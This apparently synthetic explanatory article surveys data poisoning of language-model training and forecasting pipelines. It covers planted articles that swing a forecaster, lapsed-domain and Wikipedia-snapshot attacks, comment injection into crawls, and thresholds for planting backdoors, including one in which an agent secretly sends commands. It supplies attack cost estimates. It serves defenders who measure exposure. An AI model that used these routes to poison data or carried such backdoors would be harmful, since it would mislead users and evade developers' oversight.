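# Data poisoning of training and forecasting pipelines by automated agents

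## What data poisoning is and how shared data pipelines work

Data poisoning means adding data to a source so that a model or estimate built on it goes wrong in a way the attacker wants. Language models, forecasting programs, opinion polls and prediction markets all draw on large shared pools of data, and strangers can add data to most of those pools. Automated agents, software that posts, answers, trades or publishes without a person doing each step, have made this easy.

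In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) asked a forecasting program that reads the news, "Will Tether be insolvent in 2025?" (Tether is the company behind a dollar-linked cryptocurrency). The program estimated a probability of 0.15 from the genuine news in its archive. Lu and Zhang then added five invented articles about reserve shortfalls and regulators' findings, and the estimate rose to 0.95. The question resolved to "no". They assumed an outside attacker who can only publish articles and has no access to the model, the search software or the queries. They used a stored copy of the news and a small open model, but Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, found that frontier models also follow a fabricated article.

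### From news, answers or trades to one number

Lu and Zhang consider their program's design representative of deployed systems. The language model writes search queries based on the question, and a search engine returns the articles whose text is most similar to the queries. The model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, discards those with low ratings and summarizes the rest in bullet points. It then reasons through the question five separate times, giving a probability each time, and the program reports the median. Retrieval means fetching documents when a question arrives and giving them to the model to read.

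Larger systems produce a final forecast from several initial ones. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two such systems from published descriptions. In the AIA Forecaster, ten agents each run up to six searches and make a forecast. A supervising model reads all ten forecasts, may search further, and replaces their average with its own number only when its confidence is high. xAI's system, built around its Grok model, makes eight independent forecasts and reports the mean.

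Polls and prediction markets also collect, weight and combine information. A pollster collects answers, gives more weight to people from groups underrepresented in the sample, and adds up the results. A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. It collects trades, weights them by the amount of money behind them, and combines them into a price. An attacker needs articles that rank well to influence a system that collects articles, respondents who look real to influence a poll, and money to influence a market.

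The rule for combining forecasts affects how far a planted article can shift the result. Suppose seven of eight runs forecast 0.15 and one, which found the article, forecasts 0.95. The mean is 0.25, but the median is still 0.15. If five of the eight have read the article and forecast 0.95, the median is 0.95. Taking a median removes errors that arise separately in each run, but not an error that every run shares. It gave no protection in the Tether case, presumably because all five attempts worked from the same poisoned summary.

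Forecasters usually measure the result with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. For the Tether question:

Before the planted articles: (0.15 − 0)² = 0.0225  
After them: (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025

Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The average score can improve even when an attacker is steering the forecasts. Only 15% of the questions in Lu and Zhang's test resolved to "yes", and when they planted articles that pushed every forecast towards "no", one forecaster's score improved from 0.250 to 0.217.

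### From web pages to a trained model

Most training text starts with a web crawl, an automated download of many pages. The best-known supplier is the Common Crawl Foundation, which collects pages without anyone reading them first. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that one monthly crawl collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, including 0.7 billion addresses the crawler had never visited.

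Developers usually keep the next steps secret, but the Allen Institute for AI published the whole process for one model family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that started with 104 Common Crawl releases containing 252.6 billion documents. The team extracted the text from the HTML, then used fixed rules to remove pages that were on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, too short or too long, full of symbols or repeated text, or not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication then removed exact copies (67% of what remained), near-copies such as one article on several sites with different headers, and repeated passages. The final set had 9.7 billion documents, under 4% of the original number.

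A small classifier, trained to favour text resembling chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, then scored each page for quality. The scores determined how often each page appeared in training. In the illustrative curve, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times.

None of these steps checks whether a page is true. The rules catch junk, and deduplication would reduce a thousand identical copies of a planted page to one. But the pipeline can't distinguish a well-written false page from good data, and a high quality score could lead it to include extra copies of that page. Fluent machine-written explanations probably score fairly well on a classifier like this one.

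Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses the resulting mix, which for Olmo 3 was 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 76.1% of them from web pages. A shorter "midtraining" stage then used 100 billion tokens aimed at skills such as mathematics and code. In fine-tuning, the last stage, the model learned from worked examples, from pairs of better and worse answers, and from reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. Fine-tuning sets are far smaller than the pretraining mix, so each item makes up a larger share of the data.

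Other developers use similar pipelines. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports extraction, rule-based cleaning, deduplication and model-based filtering, in that order, and *FLUX* (2026) calls the core design of Common Crawl pipelines "largely homogeneous". This similarity makes it easier for defenders to borrow methods, but it also means that an outsider who has read one published recipe can guess the rough outline of the others.

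Poison rate is the share of a dataset, in documents or tokens, that is poisoned. Large models tolerate a lot of random noise, but *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which poison rates as low as 0.001% sufficed for some attacks. In a collection of 400 million images, that rate is 4,000 images, so it helps to consider the rate and the absolute number separately. Experiments from 2025, in which about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models of quite different sizes, suggest that the absolute number may be the better guide to whether an attack will work.

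### Poisoning, contamination and prompt injection

A data pool is contaminated when some of its data does not come from the assumed source, whether or not anyone intended harm. For example, a chatbot's answers contaminate a survey of people even if the person who pasted them in only wanted the participation fee.

Polymarket, a large prediction market, seems to have produced false information of its own. It shows AI-written news timelines beside its markets. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism downloaded the timelines for 152 markets with at least $1 million at stake, over 65,000 entries in all. *Polymarket's AI Is Feeding Users Fabricated Information*, in Columbia Journalism Review, reports that almost a third of the markets with annotations had links that cited the Associated Press but did not lead to real AP articles. One entry announced a presidential run that never happened.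 Such errors don't require an attacker, but they would still mislead a forecaster that reads the timelines.

Training data can be machine-written without being contaminated. More than half of Olmo 3's midtraining tokens come from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic, but they made or chose that data deliberately and know where it is. Problems arise when text enters the data under a false description. Poisoning often involves such a description, as when an invented article is presented as reporting, but a person can also poison a source by publishing lies under their own name.

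Prompt injection differs from data poisoning. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines it as getting a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. In the indirect form, the instructions are inside a web page, email or document that the model later reads. The Tether articles contained false evidence rather than commands, and the program processed it as usual. A page on the open web can contain either. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 llms.txt files, which site owners publish for language models to read, and found that a few contained prompt injections. The distinction matters because a filter that looks for commands will let through a false report that contains none.

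### How attacks differ

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). According to the OECD's summary, it sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Poisoning attacks differ mainly in their aim, their point of entry and how much the attacker knows.

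Some attackers want to make a model or estimate less accurate overall. Others carry out targeted attacks, which aim for one false conclusion, such as that Tether is insolvent, and preferably leave everything else intact. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) puts backdoors in a class of their own, while *Securing AI Systems* (2025) counts them as a special kind of targeted attack. The choice of label matters little, but testers need to know that general degradation should show up in ordinary accuracy tests, whereas a backdoored model can pass every test that lacks the trigger.

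Hashemi Natanzi and Tang object to using the word "poisoning" without qualification because it covers pretraining data, fine-tuning data, retrieved documents and monitoring logs. How long the poison lasts depends on where it enters. Poisoned pretraining text affects the model's weights, and the effect lasts until someone retrains or repairs the model. A poisoned news article affects forecasts only while the search can find it, and Lu and Zhang's forecaster searches only the past 60 days. False survey answers distort the polls that include them, and a manipulative trade moves the price until other traders push it back.

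People easily confuse poisoned training data with poisoned content that a model retrieves when it answers a question. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology reporters. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the title, training is an unlikely explanation, because developers do not normally retrain a large model overnight. Retrieval fits the timing much better, and if the chatbots were retrieving the page, taking it down would probably fix the problem.

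Zhang and Stadie assume an attacker who knows only the forecasting question. Much of the earlier research on retrieval assumed an attacker who could tune passages against a known search system or model, which is a strong assumption about an outsider. Attackers can also use public information about how datasets are collected. Carlini and colleagues distinguish datasets that are lists of web addresses, whose contents can change before anyone downloads them, from datasets that are stored snapshots, often taken on a predictable schedule. For an outsider, a published list or timetable may be more useful than the model's internals.

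### Earlier cases, and what automated agents change

Spam filters were among the first targets. SpamBayes, an open-source filter, scored emails by how often each word had appeared in spam and in ordinary mail, and it learned from whatever arrived. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes an attack that degrades the whole filter, in which the spammer sends messages containing an entire dictionary so that the filter associates every word with spam. It also describes a narrower attack meant to make the filter misclassify a single legitimate email. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) reports that Wittel and Wu found in 2004 that random words worked against SpamBayes but not against a rival filter, CRM114. Researchers had moved on to general-purpose classifiers by the time of *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector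 Machines* (2012). Outside the laboratory, sellers were buying fake reviews to raise their ratings and vandals were rewriting Wikipedia articles. Most of them weren't trying to affect machine learning, but software learned from those pages too.

Automation has since reduced the work needed to produce each article, but the saving is small for a single attack. At the hot-dog journalist's pace, a person could write the five Tether articles in under two hours. Lu and Zhang tested 500 questions with five articles for each, and used a small language model to write them. Writing all 2,500 by hand at the same pace would take about 830 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work. Automation therefore lets an attacker target many questions at once, including obscure ones that would never have justified an afternoon of a person's time.

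Poisoned text has also become more fluent. A reader can see that the random words in a spam email are random. The forecaster's own filter gave Lu and Zhang's planted articles an average relevance rating of 5.8 out of 6, compared with 3.4 for genuine news, because they were written for that exact question. A reader may have little to identify such text by unless the generator leaves a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in its output.

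One party can also pose as many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Repeating the same content seems to achieve little. In Zhang and Stadie's tests with a single-search forecaster, going from one version of an article to eight paraphrases raised the chance that the search found any of them from 21% to 28%, within the margin of error. Four articles that told the same invented event from different angles (company earnings, rival firms, the share price, the wider economy) raised the chance from 25% to 59%. That result comes from 44 questions, and the accompanying rise in changed forecasts was too small to distinguish from noise. Still, an agent can now write all four versions from a prompt, which used to require human writers.

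An attacker can also exploit the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots. Wikipedia's editors undo vandalism within a few minutes on average, so a malicious edit made at a random moment will rarely reach a training set. But Carlini and colleagues found that the official snapshot process copies articles in a documented order, and that an outsider can predict to the minute when it will copy any given article. An edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if an editor reverts it right away. A person could time edits this way for a page or two, while software can monitor thousands of pages at any hour.

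## Estimating how hostile text gets into a training set

To estimate how exposed a training set is, a developer needs to know who could have changed its sources before the download. Researchers have quantified three ways an attacker could insert text: buying lapsed domains, timing Wikipedia edits so that a snapshot captures them, and posting comments on other people's pages. The published percentages measure different things, so comparing them takes some arithmetic.

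### Lapsed domains

Many image datasets are lists that pair each image's web address with a caption, and users download the images themselves. Maintainers publish lists because hosting the images would take too much storage (several hundred terabytes for LAION-5B, which has five billion entries) or raise privacy and copyright problems.

A dataset's maintainer records an image's address and a caption. The domain's owner later lets the domain expire, and someone else registers it and puts a different image at the old address. Anyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new image with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later user see different things at the same address. It works because users assume that the address still leads to what the maintainer saw.

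Carlini and colleagues measured this exposure by looking up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again that August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also had it for sale. They then ranked the domains by images per dollar and calculated what share of each dataset's images $1,000 would buy. The paper's text gives 0.02% to 0.79%, depending on the dataset, but one of its tables has somewhat lower figures, from at least 0.01% to at least 0.61%, so only the order of magnitude is reliable. For LAION-400M, $60 a year was enough to buy domains hosting 0.01% of the images, or about 41,000.

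Older lists of image URLs have a larger share of their images on expired domains, which an attacker can buy. Expired domains hosted 6.5% of the images in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, but only 0.29% of those in LAION-2B-en, from 2022. Even a new list can include expired domains, because some lapse while the list is being collected. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release $1,000 would have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images.

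This risk matters only if people still download the lists. To check, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains per dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset images on those domains and if those images made up at least half of its requests there. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months. The true number is probably higher, because this test would have missed anyone who split the download across several machines.

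A domain's new owner controls the image but can't change the caption. A buyer can work around this by picking domains whose captions already contain the right word. When Carlini and colleagues simulated this on LAION-400M, 1,000 swapped images per target made the model mislabel 60% of the targets.

They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. In CC3M, a smaller dataset for which they had the original images, one domain had changed both its owner and its images, and it belonged to a domain squatter serving adverts. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed by August 2022, too many to inspect, so they sampled a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. This is decent evidence against a large attack before late 2022, but they could easily have missed a small one.

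After the disclosure, the maintainers of six datasets published hashes, which are fingerprints of each file's contents, and Carlini and colleagues added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. The check still stops the attack for anyone who turns it on, but many users have a reason to leave it off. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that the check also rejects harmless images that a site has merely re-encoded. Three datasets released after Carlini and colleagues' paper had no hashes.

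Lists of addresses are still common. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes another large one, DataComp CommonPool, and notes that LAION-5B's developers reissued their list in August 2024 after removing links to child sexual abuse material. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) still describes expired domains as a way to get into training data, though it relies on a 2023 talk by Will Pearce, one of Carlini's co-authors. Text from Common Crawl is less exposed to this attack because Common Crawl stores the pages themselves. Someone who buys a domain today can change what the next crawl collects but can't alter last year's crawl.

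### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia's snapshots are also stored copies, but they are vulnerable at the moment of copying. Developers who train on a snapshot assume that editors have had time to check its contents. An attacker can defeat that assumption by editing a page just before the snapshot is taken, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

A timed edit can fail by coming after the copy, or by coming so early that an editor reverts it first. Carlini and colleagues predicted when each article would be copied from the pace of the previous snapshot. Their predictions were usually right to within about 30 minutes, though the actual copying times were themselves uncertain by roughly another 30 minutes. About 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. They conservatively counted an edit as successful only if it came before the earliest possible copying time and lasted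 past the latest possible one, and estimated that 6.5% of English Wikipedia could be poisoned.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) repeats the 6.5% figure as the share of English Wikipedia that an attacker could modify, but it is easier to interpret as a success rate per edit. To alter 6.5% of the encyclopedia, an attacker would have to edit every article once within the day or so that a snapshot takes, and Wikipedia's rate limits and bans would quickly stop that. A smaller attack is more plausible. At 6.5% per edit, getting 250 altered articles into a snapshot would take about 3,800 edits, which would still be hard to hide. Repeated edits to the same article would improve the odds, as would choosing articles that few people watch.

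Non-English Wikipedias are often easier targets. Of the 35 that Carlini and colleagues examined, 22 had higher rates than the English one. The median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Small Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing more predictable. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

Wikipedia is a tiny part of the training data for a large English model. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3. Developers often repeat it during training because they consider it reliable, so its influence is larger than its share of the documents.

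Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding a snapshot back until editors have had time to clean it. Their paper reports that researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but not that they adopted either fix. Wikimedia has since changed its snapshots for other reasons. In January 2026 it dropped the mid-month snapshot, leaving one a month, and decided to publish a new export alongside the old one (Wikimedia, 2026). According to *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (Wikimedia, 2025), the new export comes from a database table of page histories and is meant to guarantee a level of service. Neither Wikimedia document mentions timed edits.

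An attacker therefore has about half as many chances a year as before. The old system still produces the "pages-articles" file, and Wikimedia has no plan to remove it. That file contains the articles without their full edit history, so it is a natural choice for training. Frontrunning presumably still works against it. The new export might be harder to time article by article if it reads everything from the table at once, but Wikimedia doesn't promise that.

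People still use snapshots taken on a fixed date. Wikimedia Enterprise, the organisation's commercial service, released a dataset on Hugging Face from a May 2026 snapshot. *WPTokens* (2026) uses the full edit history of French Wikipedia as of 1 April 2026. To remove vandalism, its method treats any version identical to one of the previous 15 as a reversal and discards it along with the edits it undid. This works well for ordinary vandalism, but a well-timed edit gets through because it isn't reversed until after the snapshot, so it looks like any other recent edit.

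### Comments on ordinary pages

Attacks through lapsed domains and timed edits both depend on a source that the attacker can identify in advance. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies the rest of the web, where an outsider can't know which pages a developer will use. The attacker uses software to post comments on blogs and news sites, and a crawler saves each page with its comments. The developer's filters then treat the page as if its owner had written all of it, so a hostile comment can pass because the article above it is good.

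Graf and colleagues call their method of estimating the risk HALFLIFE. It multiplies three probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The first is the chance that a page accepts comments. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release for the code of known comment systems and found it on 3.4% of them.

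The second is the chance that a comment is still there after software has reduced the page to plain text. To measure this, they replaced real comments in the stored pages with short question-and-answer pairs of their own, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the extraction tool used for Dolma 3. The tool kept 71.9% of the inserted comments.

The third is the chance that the page then passes the filters. Rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages. The English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained. Deduplication of whole documents made no difference. The full calculation is:

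0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055, or 5.5%  
0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get the 250 documents of the backdoor experiments through, an attacker would need to try:

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead of 0.13%, which would lower this to about 167,000. The difference is too small to matter.

It matters much more that the 190,000 are pages tried, chosen at random, and that nearly 97% of them have no comment section. Software can skip those. The number of comments that someone must actually post is far lower:

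250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 comments

Graf and colleagues argue that even a million pages is within reach of automated commenting. If so, 6,300 posts is a modest job.

They also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But 0.13% is an upper bound. Reaching it would mean posting on every page in the crawl that takes comments, or about 73 million pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 release.

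Whether a page passes the filters apparently depends mostly on the quality of the page itself, and the wording of the comment seems to matter little. Pages passed 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% with planted ones, but Graf and colleagues don't consider the difference significant. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but the comments didn't survive filtering significantly more often.

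### Why adverts failed, and what rewriting removes

Anyone can buy adverts to put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advert slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advert loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run them.

They then reloaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most advert slots now filled, but 75.9% of the adverts sat in separate frames whose contents the host page can't read. Another 5.6% had text in the page itself, but this was Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, and none of it came from an advertiser. The second factor in the product is therefore about zero, and spending more on adverts can't make up for that. The result doesn't cover sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own pages.

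Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose after filtering them. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had passed the filters, telling the model to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Passages of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and word-for-word repetitions in 1.0%. A trigger phrase for unsafe answers survived in 6.7%, but the unsafe answers themselves survived in 70%. Plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%.

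The estimate can include rewriting as a fourth factor. This raises the number of pages to try from 190,000 to about 290,000 for a plain claim and to about 2.8 million for a trigger phrase. Rewriting therefore defends fairly well against backdoors that need an exact phrase, but poorly against false statements in ordinary prose.

### How much the estimate can bear

Graf and colleagues did not post on real sites, for ethical reasons. They changed stored copies of pages and checked that posting worked on their own test installations of WordPress, which allowed anonymous comments. WordPress runs 85% of the comment pages they found. Real sites also have spam filters, moderators and limits on posting, which a scan of the page's code can't detect. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 comment pages (23%) accepted posts from people without an account.

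The product also leaves out the crawler's schedule. "Captured" covers only extracting text from a saved page, but a crawler also has to visit the page after the comment is posted and before anyone deletes it. About a third of the addresses in Common Crawl's August 2026 release were new to it, so an attacker can't count on the next crawl returning to the same pages. Developers who run their own crawlers may visit different pages, visit them more or less often, and filter them differently.

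Other simplifications make the estimate too low. Graf and colleagues treat pages as randomly chosen, and many pages fail only because they aren't in English. Someone who posted only on English pages would avoid most of that loss and could need less than half as many comments.

The filters are probably the largest source of uncertainty, because Graf and colleagues tested only one set. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,904 raw Common Crawl pages through rebuilt versions of three other public pipelines. The FineWeb version kept 8.7% of the pages, the C4 version kept 15.3% and the DCLM version kept 0.2%. The table below replaces the 5.5% with these rates. The substitution is rough, because the pages were ordinary and each pipeline extracts text differently.

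| Assumption | Chance of inclusion per page | Pages to try for 250 | Comments to post for 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues' estimate | 0.13% | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| Only pages that need no account | 0.03% | 820,000 | 6,300 |
| Sites delete nine in ten comments before the crawl (invented figure) | 0.013% | 1.9 million | 63,000 |
| C4's filters | 0.37% | 67,000 | 2,300 |
| FineWeb's filters | 0.21% | 120,000 | 4,000 |
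| DCLM's filters | 0.005% | 5.1 million | 170,000 |

An attacker would therefore need between a few thousand and a few hundred thousand comments, or more than a million if the pipeline is strict and moderation is good. Even this wide range makes a lone person typing comments by hand an unlikely threat and a botnet that already spams blogs a credible one.

The target of 250 also applies only loosely here, because each poisoned document in the backdoor experiments contained a trigger. Graf and colleagues' comments were a few dozen words of opinion on someone else's page. Such text did shift the preferences of small models they trained, but 250 pages with one comment each may not have the same effect as 250 purpose-built documents.

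There is one real-world check on this kind of multiplication, but it covers a different route into the training set. Some site owners run "tarpits", programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Zhang and colleagues found that Common Crawl had saved 53 pages from one such maze in 2025. They searched the portions of FineWeb, a public training set, that came from two of the crawls. Those crawls had saved 36 of the 53 pages, and one of them was in FineWeb. Their rebuilt FineWeb pipeline keeps 3.0% of this maze's pages, which predicts that about 1.1 of the 36 would survive. One page is weak evidence, but it suggests that running stored pages through a rebuilt pipeline gives realistic survival rates. The check doesn't test moderation, because the people who run a tarpit own the site.

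### Making the estimate for other sources

A data team can replace most of these borrowed numbers with its own and, unlike outside researchers, can test the exact pipeline it uses. The team starts by listing its sources, who can write to each one, and how long a change has to last there to get into the training set.

For web pages, the team can take a random sample of its stored crawl and count the pages that contain text from visitors. It can then insert harmless marked passages into copies of those pages, without touching any live site, run the whole pipeline and count how many passages survive. The passages should include several kinds, such as a plain claim, a nonsense phrase and an odd trigger, because their survival rates differed after rewriting and a single overall rate would hide this. The team also needs to insert many passages. If none of 1,000 survives, the true survival rate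 could still be as high as about 0.3% (three divided by the number of trials gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, an attacker with 100,000 posts would get about 300 through.

Moderation is harder to simulate, but the team can observe its effects on ordinary comment spam, which has already faced real spam filters and crawl schedules. The team can revisit a sample of pages over several weeks, record how much spam appears and how long it stays up, and then multiply the spam's survival rate by the share that would still be there when the crawler visits.

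With a Wikipedia snapshot, the team can measure this more directly by waiting some weeks, then checking each article's later edit history and counting the saved versions that editors soon reverted. This gives the share of articles that went into training with an edit the editors rejected, whether or not anyone timed the edit to the snapshot. For a list of addresses, the equivalent is the share of entries whose domains have lapsed or changed owner since the list was published.

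Expected document counts are easier to compare than percentages. Ten thousand comments at Graf and colleagues' survival rates would give about 400 poisoned documents before any repetition. If the pipeline repeats its best pages up to seven times, as in Olmo 3's illustrative curve, some of those documents could appear seven times in the training data.

Each type of data needs its own survival rate. Zhang and colleagues collected code from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to crawlers, and ran it through the public filters for StarCoder2, a code model. The filters kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The 93.6% rate assumes that someone has already uploaded the faulty code to a public repository. Under that assumption, a team that applied the 5.5% survival rate for web pages to its code would underestimate survival by a factor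 of 17.

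## Estimating what a given amount of poison does to a model

A team that expects a few hundred poisoned documents to get through its filters must still estimate what those documents would do to the model. Until 2025, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data. Under that assumption, larger datasets would take more poisoned text to attack, so the largest models looked safest.

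### From a fixed share to a fixed number

The best-known figure was 0.1% of training tokens, from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. The researchers trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and let a simulated attacker write that share of the tokens. They planted backdoors that made the model produce gibberish, repeat private text from its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. They also tried, without using a trigger, to make models prefer one product or false fact over its rival. Every effect except compliance with harmful requests remained measurable after clean fine-tuning. The gibberish backdoor survived even at 0.001%.

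All of these models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens mattered. In Olmo 3's much larger pretraining mix, 0.1% would be 5.9 billion tokens, while 100 million tokens would be only 0.0017%.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave larger models more clean data but kept the number of poisoned documents the same, so the poisoned share of the data fell as model size increased. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given computing budget. The smallest model therefore trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The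 data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 resulting combinations three times, producing 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. To measure how far the trigger turned a model's output into gibberish, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which is high when the text is hard to predict:

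perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of each token given the text before it. A perplexity of 200 means that the typical token had roughly a 1-in-200 chance. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text had noticeably degraded by then.

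The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, and the increase then exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack still worked when the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller. If this pattern continues, larger datasets make attacks easier because they offer more places to insert the same number of documents.

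Of the three numbers of poisoned documents tested, 250 was the smallest that worked, so the true minimum could be lower. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, published charts showing that perplexity began to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, and after roughly 150 to 250 in the 600-million-parameter model. Finding fewer than 250 such documents in the training data, say 150, therefore doesn't show that a model is unaffected.

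The earlier gibberish results fit this fairly well. Poisoning 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, or 1 million tokens, worked, while poisoning 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens, had no clear effect. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 168,000 poisoned tokens failed and 420,000 succeeded. Only the rough agreement is meaningful, because the two teams used different poisoned documents and the earlier team tested its models after fine-tuning.

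### Other backdoors, and how long they last

Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that switches the model from English to German. To save computing, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

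A model processes its training text in batches and updates its parameters after each one. When a batch held many poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of updates that include some poison. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who could get only one page into the data could make that page longer. If Souly and colleagues are right, a longer page would help less than spreading the same text over many pages, but neither publication tests this.

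Once the German backdoor was working almost every time, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor's success rate slowly fell. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but not in any simple way. In one version, the success rate fell faster than in another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. They compared only three mixtures, too few to calculate how much clean training would remove a backdoor.

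The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. For every poisoned example, the Llama data also contained a harmful question that the model was trained to refuse. An attacker who doesn't control the rest of the dataset might not have these refusals to contrast with the poisoned examples.

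The required number of poisoned examples varies with the behaviour. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of about 50 fine-tuning examples for a backdoor that makes a model agree to harmful requests. This held for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The open models nearly always answered "Sure", then went on to give harmful content 60–80% of the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Sure" and stopped.

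*SilentCall* (2026) studied a more complicated behaviour, in which an agent secretly sends a command to another program. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed was about 20 times the threshold for "Sure".

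### Changing a preference without a trigger

Ordinary text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so training on it does little to remove the association. An attacker who wants to change a model's answers for everyone, however, has to compete with other web text on the subject. Graf and colleagues, whose estimate of comment survival appears above, also tested how such comments affect a model.

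Researchers trained five small models on web text containing short passages that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. For each rivalry, they used 20 new pairs of statements that were identical except that the names were swapped, and recorded how often the model assigned a higher probability to the statement the attacker would want. Clean models did so 52–55% of the time. At the highest poison rate, this rose by 19 to 21 percentage points.

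The rate alone doesn't explain the results. At 0.001%, the shift was 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. But the larger models also trained on more text, about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same rate gave them more poison. The number of poisoned tokens is easy to work out:

poisoned tokens = parameters × 40 × poison rate  
65 million × 40 × 0.01% = 260,000  
709 million × 40 × 0.001% ≈ 284,000

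The table sorts all 15 of Graf and colleagues' results this way. They measured the shifts, which are in percentage points. The token counts are calculated from their description.

| Poisoned tokens | Model size | Poison rate | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
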